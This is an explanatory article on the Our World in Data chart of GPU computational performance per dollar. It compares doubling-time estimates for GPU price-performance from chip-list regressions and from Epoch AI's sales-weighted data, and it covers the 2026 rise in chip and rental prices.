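# The Our World in Data chart of GPU computational performance per dollar

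## What the chart shows and how it is built

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) shows how many calculations per second one US dollar buys in graphics processing units (GPUs), the main hardware for training AI. Our World in Data is a website that publishes charts and articles on long-run global trends. It takes the GPU speeds and prices from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the growth of AI, and adjusts the prices for inflation. Each point represents one GPU. This ratio of performance to price is usually called price-performance, and AI forecasters care about it because it helps determine how much computing a given budget will buy in five or ten years.

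### Chips, speeds and number formats

A GPU does many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but the design also suits neural networks, because training them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of those steps a chip can do each second. Training compute, the total work that goes into training an AI model, is measured in FLOP, not FLOP/s. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), an article on why AI models have become more capable, gives the example of an RTX 3090, an Nvidia gaming card. Running at full capacity for a year, it would complete about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 35 trillion per second. The model with the most training compute on record when the article came out had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45,000 times the card's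 yearly total.

A chip's speed depends on how it stores numbers. The FP32 format uses 32 bits for each number and keeps about seven decimal digits. FP16 uses 16 bits, keeps fewer digits and usually runs faster. Since 2017 chip makers have also added tensor cores, circuits that only do the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work, and do them much faster than the rest of the chip. One chip therefore has several speeds, which Epoch AI lists for the A100, a 2020 Nvidia data-centre chip that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The last column shows each speed divided by the chip's $15,000 launch price.

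| Format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 9.7 | 0.65 |
| FP32 | 19 | 1.3 |
| FP16 | 78 | 5.2 |
| TF32, on tensor cores | 160 | 11 |
| FP16, on tensor cores | 310 | 21 |
| INT8 (whole numbers) | 620 | 41 |

Our World in Data uses the FP32 row because FP32 is a standard format that allows comparison across old and new hardware, whereas a card from 2008 has no tensor cores. But modern laboratories mostly train in 16 bits or fewer on tensor cores, and on that basis the same A100 at the same price scores 16 times higher.

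Writers on this subject usually express growth as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 41% a year it doubles in about two years, and at 32% in about two and a half.

### Computing one point

The height of a point comes from three numbers:

price-performance = peak FP32 speed ÷ (launch price × CPI in 2024 ÷ CPI in the release year)

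CPI is the US Consumer Price Index, the standard measure of what urban households pay for a broad basket of goods and services. Consumer prices rose by about 21% between 2020 and 2024, so the A100's launch price of $15,000 becomes about $18,200 in 2024 dollars. Dividing the chip's 19 trillion FLOP/s by that price gives a little over 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The point appears on the chart at May 2020, when the chip came out.

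The speed is a peak figure from the manufacturer's datasheet, which real workloads seldom reach. On 22 October 2025, Our World in Data still wrongly attributed the speeds to "AI-specific benchmark tests", but by the next day it had rewritten the text to describe theoretical peak performance.

The price is also a simplification. Epoch AI collects launch prices from hardware catalogues, news reports and other documents, and these listed prices leave out the bulk discounts that the largest buyers presumably get. Each point also stays at the launch price, so the chart doesn't show the gain in performance per dollar when a chip's price later falls. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that followed the A100, cost buyers about $30,000 in 2023 and about $26,000 in 2025.

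Our World in Data uses the CPI to adjust prices for inflation so that different years can be compared. It says a price index for AI goods and services would be ideal, but no comprehensive one exists, and the CPI at least captures opportunity cost, meaning what else the same money could have bought. Our World in Data wrote this reasoning for a different series, total investment in AI, and reused it unchanged for the chip chart.

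Adjusting for inflation with a general price index makes more sense for chips than for AI investment. Finding out what AI investment bought requires a price index for AI goods, but the chip chart already measures what the money bought, in FLOP/s. Correcting chip prices with an index of computing prices would cancel out the improvement the chart is meant to measure, so a general index is needed. The CPI is one option. Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in a separate comparison of leading data-centre chips.

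The inflation adjustment makes little difference. It makes older chips more expensive in the data, so progress looks slightly faster, but US consumer prices rose by only a little over a third between 2008 and 2022, while computing per dollar rose about a hundredfold.

### Which chips are on it

Our World in Data says the chart includes only GPUs that developers have used to train major AI models, with over 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or that manufacturers designed specifically for machine learning. The chart leaves out central processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

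That description doesn't fit the whole list, because the oldest entry, the GeForce GTX 280, is a gaming card from 2008, long before billion-parameter models. The rule in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* fits better. Epoch starts with the chips used for the models in its database of notable AI models, with no size threshold, and adds chips clearly made for machine learning, judging by their description, number formats or chip family. The resulting dataset, Machine Learning Hardware, covers over 180 processors, and the chart shows only a minority of them.

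In July 2024, the data file for Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024) covered 31 GPUs. It did not include the H100, although that was by then the standard chip for training large models. The latest file, Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), has data from February 2026 and covers 51 chips: 47 from Nvidia, three from AMD and one from Huawei. Their release dates range from June 2008, for the GTX 280, to December 2023, for AMD's MI300X. Most of the added chips came out before the newest chip in the 2024 file. The four that came out after it extend the chart by 13 months, although the latest data is about a year and a half newer.

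The chart includes no chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that accounted for most new spending on AI chips by 2025. Our World in Data gives no reason. To be included, a chip must have a launch price and an FP32 speed, and it must pass the filter. Blackwell's data-centre chips probably lack the price, since Nvidia publishes their FP32 speeds and they are plainly built for machine learning. Epoch AI notes that most of the AI chips in its sales data have no single list price, and it leaves a column empty where it lacks a figure. The lack of a list price can't fully explain the omission, though, because the H100 has none either and Epoch found a figure for it. Possibly nobody had yet entered a price for the newer chips.

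The RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, went on sale in January 2025 with a public list price of $1,999 and a public FP32 speed. If it is missing from the chart, the filter is probably responsible, since the card may not yet have been used to train a model that Epoch counts as notable.

### A hundredfold rise

Ponce (2026), in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, redrew the chart from its data file and added a line through the record holders, the chips with higher performance per dollar than any earlier chip. The line rises from roughly 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar for the GTX 280 to over 50 billion for the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, an AMD gaming card from late 2022. It ends there because none of the four later chips has a higher value.

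A hundredfold rise is 6.64 doublings. The two cards are about 14.4 years apart, so performance per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years, or grew 38% a year. Rounding in the endpoints has little effect on this result, since an 80-fold rise would give a doubling time of 2.3 years and a 120-fold rise would give 2.1. Without the inflation adjustment, the doubling time would also be about 2.3 years.

A better reason for caution is that this calculation uses only two points, the best card of 2022 and the only card on the chart from 2008, and ignores the other 49 chips. The growth rate that usually accompanies the chart, a doubling about every 2.5 years, comes from a fit to a much longer list of GPUs, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made for Epoch AI in 2022. Ponce also sees the steepest gains after 2017 and attributes them to the AI era in the subtitle, though a note further down disclaims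 any causal link. That reading is doubtful because the three record holders that Ponce labels (the GTX 280, the RTX 3090 and the RX 7900 XTX) are all gaming cards.

### Why laboratories train on chips that score badly

Nvidia released the H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, in the autumn of 2022. The speeds and memory sizes below are Nvidia's specifications. The RTX 4090's price is its list price, and the H100's is Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would lower the per-dollar figures by a few per cent.

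| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP32 speed | 82.6 trillion FLOP/s | 67 trillion FLOP/s |
| Price | $1,599 | about $30,000 |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 52 billion FLOP/s | 2.2 billion FLOP/s |
| Peak FP16 speed, tensor cores | 165 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| FP16 tensor speed per dollar | 103 billion FLOP/s | 33 billion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |

By the chart's measure, the gaming card delivers 23 times the H100's performance per dollar, yet the laboratories that train the largest models bought H100s by the tens of thousands. Tensor cores account for much of this discrepancy, since the gap shrinks to about threefold when the cards are compared on FP16 tensor speed. The H100 also offers less memory per dollar, and it does not beat the gaming card per dollar on any measure in the table.

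Data-center GPUs have more memory and faster links to other chips than gaming GPUs. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 140 GB, which requires two H100s or six RTX 4090s. Training needs several times more memory than that to hold intermediate results. When a model spans many chips, they have to exchange results at every step of training, so the speed of the links matters as much as the speed of the arithmetic. Epoch AI lists the A100's link to the other chips in its server at 600 GB per second. The RTX 4090 has no dedicated link and sends data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots at about a tenth of that rate, so a cluster of gaming cards would spend much of its time waiting for data.

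Memory can limit the performance of even a single chip. The A100 reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second from its memory and can do 310 trillion FP16 operations per second on its tensor cores, so it has to perform nearly 200 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The chart includes neither number. Epoch AI warns that actual performance depends heavily on memory, links, networking and software, and may differ a lot from the spec-sheet figures it publishes.

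The chart also leaves out running costs, which makes gaming cards look better relative to data-centre chips. An A100 draws up to 400 watts. Running it at full power for a year, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $350, or 2% of its launch price. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so the same use would cost about $390, a quarter of its price. For data-centre chips, the cost of the surrounding hardware probably matters more than the cost of electricity. Epoch AI therefore compared leading chips using one-eighth of the cost of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs, so that each chip's cost includes its share of the server and the links.

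### Present status

When the chart's page was last archived, in March 2026, Our World in Data had scheduled the next update for October 2026. It is unclear whether that update took place. The latest version available covers 51 chips and ends in December 2023. *Scaling up*, in a copy archived on 17 November 2026, still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years, citing Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 study.

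Epoch AI put the chart's source data, its hardware dataset, online in October 2024 with over 100 processors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2024), on 19 October 2026 it added an index of how much work each chip can do when running a finished model on long inputs, relative to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip.

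## Doubling times estimated from lists of chips and launch prices

Researchers estimate growth rates like the one quoted beside the chart by fitting a line through a list of chips, each with a speed, a launch price and a release date. Their doubling times range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Much of that spread depends on which chips they include and which of a chip's several speeds they use.

### Fitting the line

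If performance per dollar grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the points should scatter around a straight line:

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *b* × release date

Linear regression finds the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope *b* is the growth in factors of ten per year. Annual growth is 10^*b* − 1, the doubling time is 0.301 / *b* (0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2), and the time for a tenfold rise is 1 / *b*. A slope of 0.122 means growth of about 33% a year, a doubling every 2.46 years and a tenfold rise every 8.2 years.

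The slope is less certain when the points are more scattered. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true slope in, say, 95 of 100 repeated samples.

### Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 470 GPUs

The slope of 0.122 is the main result of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 study. They merged a list of 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs from the Median Group, a research organisation, with a list of 413 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs that Sun and colleagues compiled in 2019. After removing duplicates, near-identical versions of the same product and everything released before 2006, they had 470 GPUs, the newest from 2021. They used FP32 speeds except where they say otherwise.

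They dropped the early chips partly because general-purpose computing on GPUs barely existed then. CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for it, arrived only in 2007, so a speed in FLOP/s may not mean the same thing for an older card. They also couldn't check most of the numbers, because only one of the 15 pre-2006 entries they list, the Xbox 360's graphics chip, had a published FLOP/s figure. They add that the early data "just looks fishy in the graph".

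Besides the full list, they fitted lines to three smaller groups. The growth rates in the last column follow from their doubling times.

| Group | GPUs | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best GPU per dollar in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |
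| GPUs with an FP16 speed, FP16 | 91 | about 2.3 | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35% |

Over ten years, a doubling time of 2.07 years gives a 28-fold improvement, 2.46 years gives 17-fold and 2.95 years gives 10-fold.

The FP16 result is the least reliable. In 20 cases the listed FP16 speed was about 60 times lower than the FP32 speed, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu discarded those figures as likely errors. Some were probably correct, because Nvidia's 2016 gaming cards ran FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 speed. But the interval is so wide that the result supports few conclusions anyway, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based their main conclusion on FP32 because they had far more data for it.

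Raw speed doubled every 2.31 years on the same 470 GPUs, compared with every 2.46 years for speed per dollar. The difference implies that launch prices rose by about 2% a year, roughly in line with US consumer prices. The study describes no inflation adjustment. If its prices are in the dollars of each year, adjusting for inflation would shorten the doubling time for speed per dollar to about 2.3 years.

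A list limited to chips with known prices could also be unrepresentative. To check, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the trend in raw speed on 1,848 GPUs, with or without a known price, and got nearly the same result. The cards with known prices were faster on average but didn't improve at a noticeably different rate. This rules out one kind of bias in the speeds but doesn't test the prices, which outsiders can't easily recheck because they published their code but not their data.

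### Why they chose 2.5 years

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the figure for all GPUs to the 2.07-year figure, even though the latter comes from GPUs that AI researchers used and so looks more relevant to someone interested in AI. For the 2.07-year figure, they took 75 papers describing milestone AI models, found 42 different GPUs in them and had data for 26.

The difference between 2.07 and 2.46 years could be chance, since with only 26 chips the interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. It could also reflect a change in what AI laboratories bought. In this dataset the older machine-learning GPUs were middling in performance per dollar and the newer ones were near the top, so a line through them combines improvements in hardware with the laboratories' move to better-value GPUs. Suppose performance per dollar improves by 33% a year for every GPU, and over ten years a laboratory moves from average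 GPUs to ones twice as good as the average. The performance per dollar of its purchases will then improve by 42% a year, which is more than the 40% in the table. A laboratory that already buys the best GPUs can't get this extra improvement again.

I find the shopping argument plausible for these 26 GPUs, but it may not hold generally.

 A year later, a larger study found that machine-learning chips had historically offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs.

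Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years described the previous 15 years accurately, and that one below 2 years or above 3 was implausible. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had also assumed 2.5 years in 2020.

### Earlier estimates, Moore's law and Huang's law

Earlier estimates of the doubling time varied widely. The Median Group's 2018 analysis of GPUs gave 1.5 years, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in it, which the group corrected. In 2019 Bergal got 4.4 years for GPUs in FP32, 3.0 in FP16 and 1.8 in FP16 with fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. The 1.8-year figure probably deserves little weight, because it rests on nine data points. Studies of ordinary processors mostly measured instructions per second rather than FLOP/s, and gave 1.6 or 1.7 years. A 2019 estimate of processor price-performance since 1940 gave 2.3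 years, close to the 2022 result for GPUs.

People often compare these figures with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law doesn't cover speed or price, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treated it as a two-year doubling in FLOP/s for comparison. GPU price-performance grew slightly more slowly than that.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in its early form the claim that GPU speed grows 25-fold every five years, doubling every 1.1 years. Nvidia's 2024 version was a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced that version to a comparison of two chips using different number formats. The P100 of 2016 is listed at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, and the B200 of 2024 at 20,000 trillion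 in FP4, a 4-bit format, with sparsity. Sparsity is a hardware feature that can double the speed by skipping zeros, if at least two of every four numbers are zero.

Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. This is the gain in speed between two flagship chips, with no adjustment for their prices.

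### Epoch AI's later figures

Hobbhahn returned to the subject with Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). They compiled data on 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning, including Google's TPUs, and had enough price data for 33. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years on those 33 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For GPUs in general, they again found a doubling time of 2.5 years.

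Where they had a launch price, they adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. This converts FLOP/s per dollar into total FLOP per dollar but doesn't change the slope of the trend, because every chip is given the same lifetime. For chips available only to rent, such as TPUs, they took Google's cloud prices on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% was profit. The data therefore mix launch prices with 2023 rental prices. An older chip's rental price may already reflect years of price cuts, which would make old chips look cheaper than they were at launch and the trend look slower.

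The same study found that FP16 on tensor cores was, on average, about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, a gain that an FP32 trend leaves out. At the historical rate, FP32 speed would take about seven years to increase eightfold.

Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gave another Epoch AI estimate, equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard showed growth of 37% a year, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. That figure may come from Epoch AI's comparison of leading data-centre GPUs by server cost, but the method note for that comparison gives no growth rate. By 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) instead showed growth of 49% a year since 2023, weighted by what buyers spent on each chip.

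### Counting tensor cores on data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT included only Nvidia data-centre GPUs in their list, which has 102 chips, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They fitted the same kind of line, but for each number format they used the chip's fastest speed, whether or not it comes from tensor cores. Chips made before 2016 had no FP16 hardware, so they used those chips' FP32 speed instead.

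Without sparsity, FP16 speed grew 62.3% a year and FP32 speed 51.4%. Launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years. Counting sparsity raises these growth rates to 49.7% and 39.6%, though many workloads can't use sparsity.

For the fastest GPU of each year, speed grew about six percentage points faster than on the full list, but launch prices rose 22.7% a year, so performance per dollar grew 2 to 3 points more slowly.

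All these prices are in launch-year dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation, to make them easier to compare with official price statistics. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period, so in constant dollars the growth rates would be about 44% and 35%, with doubling times of 1.9 and 2.3 years.

### How far the criticism of Epoch AI changes the result

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI's list of about 170 devices gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use for AI. They also object that Epoch AI tracks tensor-core speeds separately from ordinary ones, although both kinds of circuit take up space on the same chip and a designer can trade one for the other. Their comparison without sparsity is below, with doubling times added.

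| | Speed: Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed: Epoch AI | Per dollar: Del Sozzo and colleagues | Per dollar: Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% (1.4 years) | 36% (2.3 years) | 41% (2.0 years) | 30% (2.6 years) |
| FP32 | 51% (1.7 years) | 28% (2.8 years) | 31% (2.5 years) | 30% (2.6 years) |

The 36% figure matches the rate in Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and the 30% figure matches the rate in Rahman's title.

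The choice of method greatly affects estimates of growth in raw speed. Over ten years, 62% a year gives a gain of about 125-fold, while 36% a year gives about 22-fold. For performance per dollar, the FP16 gap is smaller, about 31-fold against 14-fold, and the FP32 gap nearly disappears.

The close FP32 match is partly a coincidence, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32, a tensor-core format that Nvidia introduced in 2020, as FP32. TF32 has only 19 bits and is about seven times as fast as ordinary FP32 on an H100. A sevenfold jump spread over 18 years adds about 11% a year. Without it, their FP32 growth per dollar would be under 20% a year, well below Epoch AI's 30%. So rising prices offset some of the speed that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained from tensor cores, and the combined effect happens to leave them near the rate for a broader list.

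Counting tensor cores makes sense for measuring what AI developers gained, because developers use them. It is riskier for predicting future gains, because the FP16 trend includes the move from 32 bits to 16 and the arrival of tensor cores, and neither can happen again in the same form. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that growth will continue at these rates, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as lower precision and putting two chips in one package.

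Their paper also discusses an estimate by Martin Baily and colleagues (2025) that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell about 24% a year. Taken literally, that means performance per dollar grew 32% a year. But Baily and colleagues also report that speed grew 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which implies that performance per dollar grew only about 24%. Their figures leave out tensor cores and mix gaming cards with data-centre ones.

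### Equal weights and uncertain prices

All of these regressions count each chip once, however many units it sold, so an obscure variant affects the line as much as a best-seller released on the same day at the same price. Restricting the list to data-centre GPUs, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did, removes many irrelevant cards but doesn't solve this problem. Their list has 14 model names from Kepler, Nvidia's 2012 generation, and four from Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra combined. It includes the K40c and K40d as separate entries, whereas Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged them because their specifications were essentially identical. The slope therefore describes what manufacturers put on sale, and buyers may have done better or worse.

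Price data are weaker for data-centre chips than for gaming cards, because the top data-centre chips usually have no list price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs, and they approximated the B300's price from that of a multi-GPU system. They also took some prices from Epoch AI's dataset, so the two groups' performance-per-dollar results aren't fully independent.

An error in prices affects the doubling time only if it changes over time. If all buyers had always paid 20% below list price, the whole line would move up but its slope would stay the same. If discounts on data-centre GPUs had instead grown steadily from zero in 2007 to 30% in 2025, the FP16 growth rate would be about 44% a year rather than 41%. Shortages have the opposite effect. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data end in 2021, when many gaming cards sold for well above list price, so buyers got less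 performance for their money than the line shows. The published confidence intervals don't cover these errors because they measure only the scatter of points around the line.

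## Doubling times estimated from what buyers spent

Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

### The calculation

For each quarter, Epoch AI computes

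performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where *i* runs over 24 chips. This equals the average of the chips' individual figures, weighted by each chip's share of spending. TPP stands for Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. In 8 bits it runs twice as fast and gets the same TPP. The multiplication is meant to stop a chip from looking better just because it uses shorter numbers.

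Of the 24 entries, seven are from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese firm Cambricon. The numbers of units sold come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. Epoch infers them from company revenues, disclosures and analysts' estimates, and most are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Prices are for the chip or module without its server. Each chip's price is held constant, except the H100's, which falls a little each year.

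The last quarter of 2025 shows how the weighting works. The second column compares each chip with an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 (Nvidia, Blackwell) | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 (Nvidia, Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
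| TPU v6e (Google) | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.3, so the average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. An H100 at $26,000 provides 0.61 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, so the average was about 1.4 trillion.

### One large step

Almost all of the growth came from a single change of generation, the switch to Blackwell chips. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on H100s, performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar on those dates was 1.3, 2.0 and 2.3 times that of the H100. It rose by only 2 or 3% in the final quarter,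 perhaps because the switch was mostly complete.

A straight line fits such a series badly, and the growth rate depends heavily on where the line starts and stops. The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last, 2.75 years later, which is growth of about 40% a year. Starting one quarter later gives 48%, because the average fell by 6% between the first two quarters.

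Fitting a line to the rounded figures in Epoch AI's table reproduces its estimate of 49% a year. Fitting only 2023 and 2024 gives 19% a year, and fitting only 2024 and 2025 gives 83%. Both are far outside the published interval of 36% to 66%. That interval comes from resampling the 12 quarters, so it reflects how much the result depends on particular quarters within the window. It doesn't account for how the result would differ if the window had included two changes of hardware generation, or none.

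### Chips priced near production cost

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for most of this period their chips had no market price. Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, such as Broadcom. That price includes the partner's margin but not the profit that Google or Amazon makes by renting the chips out. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, which is much larger than the partner's margin.

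Google rates the TPU v6e at 918 trillion FP16 operations per second, slightly below the H100. Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar then implies a price of about $4,100 for the TPU, compared with $26,000 for the H100. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). If that margin applied to the H100, the chip would cost about $6,500 to make. Using that cost instead of the purchase price would shrink the TPU's lead in performance per dollar from nearly sixfold to about one and a half times.

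This overstates the performance per dollar of Google's and Amazon's chips but has little effect on the overall trend. Fitting the line only to the Nvidia chips that the table lists separately gives growth of 48% a year. Google's cheap chips were in the data from the beginning, so they raise the average performance per dollar in the early quarters as well as the late ones. The effect on the trend could change with the 2026 data, because Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to count the prices those customers pay. The average TPU would then look more expensive even if Google's own costs stayed the same.

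### Why the result is higher than those from chip lists

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years is equivalent to growth of 33% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in FP16. Number formats and inflation explain much of the gap between these rates and 49%.

The effect of inflation is the simplest to measure. Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% without an inflation adjustment, and neither of the other two studies describes one.

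The number format matters more. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used FP32, which leaves out the tensor cores, and in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data the choice between FP32 and FP16 alone makes a difference of nearly 10 percentage points. Epoch AI's measure also counts 4-bit speed. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB200 and GB300 are equally fast in 16 and 8 bits, but the GB300 is 50% faster in 4 bits. Epoch AI must have used the 4-bit speed, because it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's 2016 data-centre chip, and 16-bit speeds would give a ratio of about 130.

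A developer who works in 8 or 16 bits doesn't benefit from that extra 50%. Rating the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, with every other chip unchanged, lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% and makes the GB300 slightly worse value than the GB200. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit speed in its sales database because it understands 8-bit formats to be widely used for both training and running models. It adds that the choice of measure usually makes no difference, but the GB300 is an exception and accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter.

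With the 8-bit speed and no inflation adjustment, the sales-weighted figure would be about 37% a year, a little below Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41%. That difference is too small to be meaningful, given how much the figures depend on the window chosen. IFP, a Washington think tank, also argues that the best chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) are "highly competitive" with Blackwell on price-performance, although Blackwell is far ahead on 4-bit speed per chip.

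The effect of the period is harder to isolate. Epoch AI's three years contain one change of generation, whereas the chip lists cover 15 years or more. The GB300 offers about 37 times the P100's performance per dollar. Over roughly nine years, that is also growth of 49% a year, or about 42% using 16-bit speeds. This comparison uses only two chips, but it suggests that 2023 to 2025 as a whole was not an unusually good period.

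Fitting an unweighted line to the same 24 chips could show how weighting by spending affects the estimate. Epoch AI publishes the prices needed for this, but the quarterly table alone isn't enough because it combines 17 of the chips into "Other". The table does show that weighting can lower the average as well as raise it. The H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls on China, has less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025, and without it that quarter's average would have been 9% higher.

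Prices are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements, and gives no intervals for total chip costs. The H100's price cuts add less than one percentage point to the growth rate. Blackwell's price has a larger effect. If buyers paid 10% more for it than Epoch AI assumes, growth would be about 45% instead of 49%, and people outside the deals can't rule out an error of that size.

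### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. The series extends two years past the newest chip on the Our World in Data chart, but it doesn't cover a later year in which prices rose sharply.

Memory was a large part of the cause. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the added cost. In August, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that large customers had been told to expect price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on Nvidia-based servers shipped from early 2027. The increases applied to both Blackwell systems and the next generation, Vera Rubin.

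A 15% price rise reduces performance per dollar by 13%, which cancels about four months of growth at 49% a year. Epoch AI's method would probably capture only part of that rise, because it leaves out the rest of the server. Nvidia also seems to be absorbing some of the cost. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. But Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

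Rents rose faster than purchase prices. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis's survey of one-year contracts, rates on the trading platform Ornn reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the cloud company Nebius's on-demand price list, reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Source of price | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
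|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Ornn | H100 | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (September 2026) | +22% |
| Nebius | H100 | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
| Nebius | B200 (Blackwell) | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) | +19% |
| Nebius | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) | +21% |

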